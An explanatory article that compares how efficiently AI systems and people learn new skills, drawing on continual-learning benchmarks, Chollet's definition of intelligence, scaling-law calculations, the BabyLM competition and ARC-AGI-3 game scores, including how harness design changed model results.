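# Sample efficiency and skill acquisition in AI systems compared with humans

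## What sample efficiency means and where a model can learn

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Skill acquisition is learning to do a task that the learner could not do and had not encountered before. Researchers use both ideas to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people, and most of the comparisons now concern language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they can fail to retain something a user explained to them the day before.

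Suppose a new employee and a language model both start work on an unfamiliar company database on Monday, with nobody to explain it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around such a database. One table of product reviews is named g2_reviews, a column headed vrf records whether a review is verified, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The employee and the model both have to run trial queries to learn these details, and by the afternoon both may need hardly any. On Tuesday the employee still remembers that electronics are priced in cents, but the model, started in a fresh session, no longer has that information and has to run the trial queries again. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the same work, Asawa (2026) describes this as repeatedly spending effort on discovery.

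### How a model gets its knowledge

The reason lies in how developers make a language model. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which include words, parts of words and punctuation (Frank, 2023). On average a token is a little less than a word. The model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network produces useful behaviour.

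In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and gains most of its general knowledge. Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that a model fresh from pretraining is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data for a particular purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

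The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). The developer uses computing power to generate attempts, picks out the good ones with the checker, and trains the model to predict those. This works only if the model already has some chance of producing a right answer, which he says is why developers also buy many worked examples from human experts.

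A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Whatever the model found out on Monday was in its context window, which is the text and images it can take into account at one time, including its own replies. Anthropic compares the window to a working memory, separate from the data the model trained on. Researchers use the term in-context learning when material in the window improves a model's performance on a task without changing its weights. This explains both the quick answers on Monday afternoon and what happened on Tuesday, when the new session opened with an empty window.

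### Three places to keep experience

A system could store Monday's experience in its context window, in external notes or in its weights, and Asawa considers all three legitimate ways to carry learning forward.

The simplest way to keep an experience is to leave all of it in the context window. This preserves it word for word, including details that only later prove important. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. But He (2026) warns in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, that as old material accumulates, developers eventually hit the limit or start paying for text that no longer helps. Quality can slip well before the limit, since accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. The experience is lost when the session ends, and parts of it may be lost sooner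 if the software cuts or condenses the history to save room. The way the software handles the history can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the software retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

External notes remain after the session ends. They can be a text file that the model writes for itself or a database that the surrounding software searches. The "memory" in consumer chatbots is a separate store of this kind, which the model uses much as it would an attached file. A one-line note about cents and dollars would prevent Tuesday's mistake. But notes contain only what a person or program wrote down, and they have no effect until the right ones are back in the context window. They also go out of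 date. If the company renames its tables over the weekend, queries based on last week's notes will fail.

Notes also don't reliably save money. When Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a run cost an average of $18.4 with the full history in the context window, $14.3 with a notepad, and $62.8 with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons from earlier tasks.

Changing a model's weights lets it retain what it has learned without a reminder in the context window. This first requires a training run, suitable data, and a way to check that the new training has not sharply damaged older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Low-rank adaptation needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone, but according to Transformer it is unsuitable for larger changes of skill. Learning in the weights survives the end of a session,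 though later training can overwrite it. Developers keep weights fixed after release more by convention than by necessity. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November preprint in which a model edited some of its own weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

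Models can often learn a new task well in context, as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes, but there is no dependable, universal method for carrying that knowledge beyond the context. A human employee does this simply by retaining what they learned from one day to the next. Updating a model's weights often, or separately for each user, is expensive and technically awkward.

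### Chollet's definition

With enough data, a system can reach almost any level of skill, so skill is a poor measure of how well it learns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, based a definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. Chollet argued that even a lookup table could master a video game if someone could generate unlimited data for it. The table would hold a very dense sample of situations with a good move for each, and any new situation would get the move listed for the most similar stored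 one.

He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it received and how far the test departs from the practice. In simplified form, each task contributes

*skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

to the total. The full version takes the expected result over the courses of training that could bring the learner to the required skill, weights each task by its value, and averages over the tasks in the range.

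Chollet measured priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using the lengths of computer programs. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the learner, added up over each step of training and divided by the length of that solution. If a quick learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps, the next ninety repetitions add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given the learner's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program also works in the test.

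In a hypothetical example, two learners both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its contribution is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9. The second needs experience of 0.7, so its contribution is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.5.

Nobody can run this calculation on a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The definition still shows what a fair comparison has to control. Pretraining counts as a prior once a new task begins, so a model that has read the documentation of many databases and an employee who has used three start with different priors. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence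 but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. That doubt seems fair, but the measurements do not depend on resolving it.

### Four quantities under one name

Arguments about whether models learn efficiently often run together quantities that have different units and different answers.

The most dramatic comparisons between humans and AI systems look at how much data it takes to train a learner from scratch. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions.

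The extra data needed to learn one more skill is a separate quantity, since the learner already knows a good deal when it begins. The two are most often confused in discussions of driving. Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems have needed vastly more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody really learns to drive in thirty hours, because the lessons are a fine-tuning stage on top of years of life. Patel answers that a gap of at least a thousandfold remains even if the teenager's sixteen years of life are included. He adds that an already pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts for each new skill and hundreds to thousands of rollouts on each task. These are round figures from an essayist, but the objection about life experience is much weaker against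 this second comparison, because the model also has earlier training to build on.

Sample efficiency can also be measured in actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the puzzle games mentioned above, defines action efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve an environment the first time they see it. Reasoning between moves does not count, so a model could think at great length and expense and still score as efficient.

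On Tuesday, the employee showed improvement from one task to the next. Asawa and colleagues measure this kind of improvement by running a system twice on the same tasks, once keeping its experience from each task to the next (the stateful run) and once erasing it (the stateless run). The gain is the reward in the stateful run minus the reward in the stateless run. In their database test, the reward is the fraction saved of a budget of 15 exploratory queries. A model that saves 12 queries on a question with its history and 3 without it has rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, so its gain is 0.6. To compare different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement left in the stateless run.

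| Quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Data to train from nothing | About 200 million tokens by adulthood (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Extra data for one more skill | A textbook problem once or twice (Patel) | Hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task |
| Actions in a new environment | Median of the players who completed each level | GPT-6 Astra: fewer than that median on 96% of levels |
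| Improvement from one task to the next | No people in the ranking by Asawa and colleagues | Best system: 25.4% of the available room |

The action count comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, and applies to runs in which the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Astra is a leading model of the kind in the table's top row, which requires large amounts of training data, yet it needed fewer moves than most people. These findings are compatible because extensive earlier training may be what lets a model work out a new game in few moves. The last row covers older models, so it cannot show how Astra would perform over a series of tasks.

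### Continual learning and general ability

Continual learning means improving through successive experience while keeping what is still useful from before. Asawa defines it as sample-efficient learning during operation that stays stable over long horizons, so sample efficiency is one part of it. The model on Monday afternoon was sample-efficient but lacked the stability. Conversely, a system that a company retrains every night on millions of logged conversations might improve for years while learning very little from each one. A continual learner also has to give up beliefs that have stopped being true, such as the old table names.

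Sample efficiency also differs from general ability. A model that is already excellent at database queries can earn a high reward on every question and have a gain of zero. A system that learns inefficiently may still be useful. Patel emphasizes the gap, but he points out that a developer can spread the cost of training across billions of sessions, which no employer could do with one slow student. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. Efficiency on one kind of task also does not establish generality. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to claim that Astra had this ability, partly because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

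Counts of training data and scaling laws, the equations that relate a model's error to its size and its data, help show how much training a model needs when it starts from nothing. They do not show how quickly the finished model learns anything afterwards. To measure what it takes to add one more skill, researchers either train the skill into the weights or supply examples and manuals in the context window, and the two methods can give very different results for the same skill. With games that are new to both people and models, researchers can count the actions each takes during a single visit to each game. Measuring improvement between tasks requires paired runs, one in which the model keeps information from earlier tasks and one in which it does not. Observing deployed products can show whether such improvement also happens in ordinary use, provided the observer can rule out that the company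 released a better model in the meantime.

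## The data in a human lifetime and in a training run

Patel's June 2026 count is based on a guess that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in 11.7 million words a year and about 210 million by the age of 18. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to 200 million tokens. The total should be somewhat higher in tokens than in words, but the difference is tiny compared with the size of a training set. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large as this estimate, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times as large. The millionfold gap Patel mentions would require 200 trillion tokens.

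Published counts of the words children hear are lower than Patel's figure, which implies a wider gap between human and training data. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a 2017 estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues of 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child would hear 36 to 126 million words over 18 years. Patel's figure also covers reading, which probably explains part of the difference.

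Developers of open models often publish the size of their training sets. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, or 74,000 and 180,000 human lifetimes by Patel's count. The companies with the strongest closed models generally keep that number secret, so outsiders can't check the figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens.

These ratios were much smaller a few years ago. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) trained on 300 billion tokens (1,500 lifetimes). Chinchilla, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained on 1.4 trillion (7,000 lifetimes). Qwen 3 used 120 times as much text as GPT-3. Developers added text because they had it and because it made the models better, so the increase doesn't show that models have become 120 times worse at learning. The raw ratio therefore partly reflects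 developers' choices. It also isn't a true measure of sample efficiency, because it doesn't hold performance fixed.

### Driving

In driving, at least, people and AI systems learn the same task. Patel estimates that self-driving cars needed three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager, even if all sixteen years of the teenager's life count as training. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours, which implies about 90 million to 900 million hours of data for the cars.

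Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system, or about 330 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's cars have covered around 200 million miles without a driver, or about 7 million hours, only about 70 times the teenager's life. Neither figure measures training data directly, because a company need not train on every mile its cars cover, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Patel's factor looks plausible for Tesla but is hard to confirm for Waymo.

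Network size may explain some of the remaining gap. The network that steers a car has to run on the car's computer, which can hold far fewer weights than a datacentre can, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same performance. But nobody seems to have a general learning algorithm that could take in sixteen years of video, books and simulated worlds and then learn to drive in 20 hours of lessons, even on a computer too big for a car. If one existed, it would presumably be an easier way to start than the one Tesla and Waymo took. The example therefore suggests that current methods are missing something, but it gives only a very rough idea of how much.

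### Evolution, the senses and breadth

Defenders of the models often say that evolution pretrained humans over billions of years, so a newborn shouldn't count as starting from nothing. Patel responds that the human genome takes up only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome can be stored in even less space than he says. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it needs two bits per letter, or 750 megabytes in total. A model with 5 trillion weights at two bytes each needs 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much.

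The genome clearly can't hold anything like a trained network, but it could hold compact and very good learning machinery, and Patel accepts that evolution probably found some. His storage argument refutes only the claim that we inherit our knowledge ready-made. He also points out that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining.

Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. With sight, sound and the other senses included, Patel estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That shrinks the gap a great deal: 10 trillion training tokens against 100 billion from the senses is a factor of 100, and 100 trillion against 10 billion is a factor of 10,000. In raw bits the gap can even reverse. A human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 250 terabytes over the waking hours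 of the first 12 years, whereas 36 trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 72 terabytes. (Most of what a child sees is much the same from one second to the next, so the raw figure overstates what there is to learn from it.)

Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This reply works well for vision, because the eyes supply nearly all of those bits and people who have never been able to see do fine without them. It is weaker against the idea that children learn by acting in a world they can touch and move around in, since blind children do that too. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count for this, and signed conversation is language input just as speech is.

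Breadth probably explains a good part of the ratio. A single model covers law, organic chemistry, dozens of programming languages and many human ones, far more than any person knows. Suppose, generously, that a fair comparison is with a thousand specialists whose lifetimes of language don't overlap at all. Together they would have taken in 200 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the smallest training set in Patel's range. It would take 50,000 such specialists for breadth to explain the whole ratio.

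### What a larger model could save

The last objection is that building bigger models might close the gap, since larger models need less data for the same result. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is far from certain, the brain is 20 times as large.

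This can be worked out from a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one equation to the results:

*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. *A/N^a* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and *B/D^b* is the extra loss from finite data. The constants *A*, *B*, *E*, *a* and *b* come from the fit. Because the two extra losses are added together, a larger model reduces only the first.

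The computing power for training is roughly proportional to *N × D*. On a fixed budget, the loss is lowest at the point where making the model slightly larger and the data slightly smaller no longer helps, and calculus puts that point where

*a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b*

Researchers call a model that meets this condition compute-optimal. Its size penalty is *b/a* times its data penalty, so together the two come to *(1 + b/a) · B/D^b*. Now let *N* go to infinity. The size penalty vanishes, and the data can shrink to some smaller amount *D′* before the data penalty alone grows to the old total:

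*B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b*

*D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)*

The result does not depend on *E*, *A*, *B* or the size of the original model. With the published exponents, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5, which Patel gives as about 10.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the equation. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla team confirmed this. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. Epoch's exponents, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, imply about 20 and reduce the saving to 7.1 times. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification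 of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a later paper on recovering data from figures, supports Epoch's finding that the original error margins were far too narrow. It does not change the main finding that model size and data should grow together.

Only very different exponents would change the conclusion. If *a* and *b* are equal, an infinitely large model reduces the data needed by a factor of *2^(1/b)*, which reaches 50,000 only when *b* is about 0.064, less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate. The brain is also finite. For a compute-optimal model, a twentyfold increase in parameters reduces the data needed by a factor of 4.1 with Epoch's exponents and 4.5 with the published ones.

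The weak assumption is that the starting model is compute-optimal, because many current models aren't. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run afterwards. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. A small model trained on that much data has a large size penalty and a small data penalty, so an infinitely large model could match it with much less data. The table shows the result for a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, using each group's full set of constants.

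| Constants | Saving from a compute-optimal start | Saving from 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens | Tokens still needed in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 8.5 times | 81 times | 197 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 times | 175 times | 91 billion |

Patel's factor of 10 is therefore too low for many of the models people use. His conclusion still holds, because even an infinitely large model would need 90 to 200 billion tokens, or 450 to 1,000 human lifetimes of language.

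There are good reasons not to read more into the equation than this. The largest model in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the equation to an infinitely large model is a long extrapolation. Every run used less than one full pass over its data, and all the models shared one basic architecture and training method. Equal loss is also an odd standard for comparing models with people, who are worse at guessing the next token than even fairly old language models. Patel may well be right that humans are on a different scaling curve, but the equation only limits what comes from making the same kind of model bigger. A better way of learning would have its own constants, or a different equation. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that human learning proves that some combination of algorithm, objective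 and architecture can do better.

### More computing power, the same text

Kim and colleagues studied a case that the Chinchilla experiments had left out. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a human lifetime, and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power. They chose this case because, by their figures, the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%.

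The usual ways of using extra computing power, repeating the training text and enlarging the model, both stopped working. After enough passes, or with enough parameters, the model began to overfit, meaning that it fit chance features of its training text and did worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this mainly with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training so that only well-supported patterns keep large weights. Their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss fell steadily as the models grew. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which worked better than using a single very large model.

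The researchers estimated that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match a single, infinitely large model with the stronger weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the full method as both the size and the number of models approach infinity. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best system they built, a group of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. The final model can also be small, because when eight smaller models generated text to train a new one of the same size, the new model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

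These are real gains from fairly ordinary changes, which suggests that researchers hadn't tried very hard to save data while text was plentiful. We can't simply multiply the fivefold gain by the factor of 7 or 8 from the scaling law, because the fivefold figure already assumes infinitely large models. The experiments also stopped at 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to last at larger scales, but they base this on fitted curves. Even if the advantage lasts, a factor of five is small compared with 50,000.

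The same methods saved more data when the model had already been trained. The team took an existing 3-billion-parameter model and trained eight copies of it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using smaller batches and repeated passes. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of that advantage came from better settings, since the ordinary training used an earlier team's defaults.

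### What models learn from 100 million words

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, is a more direct test than loss on web text of whether a model has learned what a child learns. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and the organisers test its grasp of grammar and meaning. Many of the tests check whether the model gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training collection, which includes 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film and television subtitles.

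Models do surprisingly well on this little text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning entries in the first round beat Llama 2, a Meta model with a vastly larger training set, on the competition's own tests. This is good evidence that a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and strong evidence against treating the 50,000-fold ratio as a measure of how much more data a network needs to learn a language. But Llama 2 was built to do much more than these tests measure, so the result doesn't mean that the small models could replace it.

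In the early rounds, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, and in 2024 those who used more computing power tended to score higher. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, so since 2025 the organisers have limited total exposure, including repeats, to a billion words in the larger category, normally ten passes through the text. Some entries still beat the best methods of earlier years under the new limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that computing power no longer fully tracked performance, so better methods seem to have contributed.

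One such method changes what the model has to predict. In the 10-million-word category, the 2025 winner on standard language tasks learned to fill in words hidden within a text, and the choice of hidden words changed as training went on. Other strong entries combined this with ordinary next-word prediction, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a Chinese counterpart that drew 18 teams. Its two best systems also read whole passages in both directions at once, although the third-placed system read only from left to right, as chatbots do.

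Training language models on images as well as text has helped much less than the argument about the senses would suggest. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that current architectures still struggle to use visual information when learning language. Gul and colleagues report that no entry in the 2025 challenge trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. These results don't tell us much about whether sight helps children, because captioned photographs are a poor approximation of what a child experiences and the failure may lie in how these models combine images and words.

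The results of the 2026 round are due at a workshop in Budapest in late October. They will need careful interpretation, because entrants may now use a second, more heavily trained model as a teacher. Text the teacher generates counts towards the limit of 100 million words, and the rules forbid copying its internal states or its full predictions. But the teacher may itself have been trained on far more than 100 million words, and its feedback could pass some of the benefit to the entrant's model.

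A more serious limitation in every round has been that BabyLM models can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples, even though they can often tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Large models can learn tasks this way, as can a child who has encountered the same number of words as a BabyLM model. Gul and colleagues note that this ability, called in-context learning, is hard to get from models this small, and they list it as an open problem.

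## Unfamiliar games played by people and models

Unlike the BabyLM models, large language models can often pick up a new task without retraining. Games make it easy to measure how quickly they do this, because researchers can count every move a person or program makes before winning. Researchers were already comparing people and programs on games before large language models existed, and the early programs did badly compared with people.

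In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the deep Q-network, an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels and the score. It reached more than three quarters of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. But it had trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 38 days of continuous play and more than 450 times as much as the tester, who had practised for about two hours. Other researchers then adopted two hours as a limit for their agents. By 2021 an agent called EfficientZero, trained within that limit, scored above the human level on the median game of 26, though it remained far behind humans on some of the others.

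Neither count was quite fair. The agents started each game with random weights, whereas the tester already knew what ladders and keys are for, and people play much worse when researchers disguise such objects. But the agents could train on the same recorded frames many times, and the frame count did not include that repetition. A language model also does a lot of uncounted computation between moves, but unlike those agents it starts with relevant knowledge, since its training text describes far more games than any tester has played.

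### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and designed its games so that knowledge of other games would help as little as possible. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The models and the human testers got the same instructions, which amounted to little more than that they were playing a game and should win.

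According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers based the games only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check for novelty, they treated two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

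*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game called ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal and has to rotate or recolour it on the way to match a target. Energy is limited, and the player also has to discover that each refuelling station works only once. The public games have six to ten levels each. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

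Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less with them.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Most games had around ten players, who each got one attempt with a soft limit of 20 minutes and earned a session fee plus $5 for finishing. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two players completed every level and sent the rest back to their designers. This selection guaranteed that its claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 would be true of the finished set. The claim means that every game is solvable, but the average person scores much lower than 100%.

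ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, in which people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80.

Scores differ from completion rates because players earn credit for the levels they finish and lose credit for wasted moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong post, gives a rougher guess of 40 to 80%. The average on the private games is presumably lower, since people find those harder too.

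### The scoring formula

ARC Prize scores a model on each level by comparing the number of actions it took with a human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if there is an even number. Because this excludes people who didn't finish, the "median human" in ARC Prize's results can be someone unusually good at the game. For example, only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the higher of their two action counts.

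If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

*level score = (h/a)²*

A model that matches a baseline of 10 actions scores 100%. If it takes 20 actions it scores 25%, and if it takes 100 it scores (10/100)², or 1%. (This last case is ARC Prize's own illustration, but it couldn't happen on the official leaderboard, where a run stops after five times the human number of actions. The model would run out at 50 and score zero.)

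The score for a game is an average over its levels, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Levels the model doesn't complete score zero. The final score is the average over all the games.

A model can also beat the baseline, and ARC Prize limits how much it gains from doing so. Its paper is inconsistent about how. The printed formula applies the cap before squaring:

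*level score = min(1.15, h/a)²*

This allows a level score of up to 1.15², or 132%. But the text of the same paper puts the maximum at 115%, and ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio first and then limits the result to 1.15. Zeng and colleagues write the formula the second way as well:

*level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)*

This is very probably the right version. The difference matters when a model does very well on some levels and badly on others, because scores above 100% on the good levels can make up for the bad ones. Suppose a model gets the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes 50% more actions than the baseline on the fifth. With the cap after squaring, its game score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.444) ÷ 15, or 91.5%. With the cap before squaring, the same play scores 103%, which a separate limit on the game score reduces to 100%. Models far below human efficiency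 never reach the cap, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the low scores of early 2026.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* dates the current cap and baseline to 14 April 2026. Before that, the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level, and the score for each level was capped at 100%.

In a post, momom2 accuses ARC Prize of choosing its metrics to make people look good and models look bad. ARC Prize says it uses squaring because a model shouldn't get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which is reasonable enough. But momom2 is right that the formula is informative mainly near human performance. A model that finishes every level of every game in twice the human number of actions scores 25%. A model that plays the first three levels of each six-level game perfectly and then gets stuck gets a similar score, 29%, though the two would be very different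 learners.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The table shows how quickly results on the semi-private games changed. It combines ARC Prize's reports with Zeng and colleagues' list of published scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
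| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also uses the developer's features for managing context. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

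Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW made the same mistake and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large jump for models released two months apart.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with people level by level, counting only the levels Astra completed. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of these levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize doesn't state whether the levels came from the public games, the semi-private ones or both.

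ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules, and otherwise tend to fail. This surprised the organization, which had expected even a model capable of finishing a game to need much more exploration than a person.

Later results support the same conclusion. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter, and that the research group Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The winning entries can run offline, without a commercial model on its developer's servers. Tufa Labs had also won a small trial competition in the summer of 2025, with 12.58%. Competition scores are a different kind of evidence from Astra's score, though, because builders can design their entries specifically for these games.

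### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI investigated the official harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but scored poorly on simple puzzles. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Past moves and brief notes remained, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of Sol's early experiments.

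OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. These changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, within ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Sol also produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show the same effect. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and took less than a third of the time.

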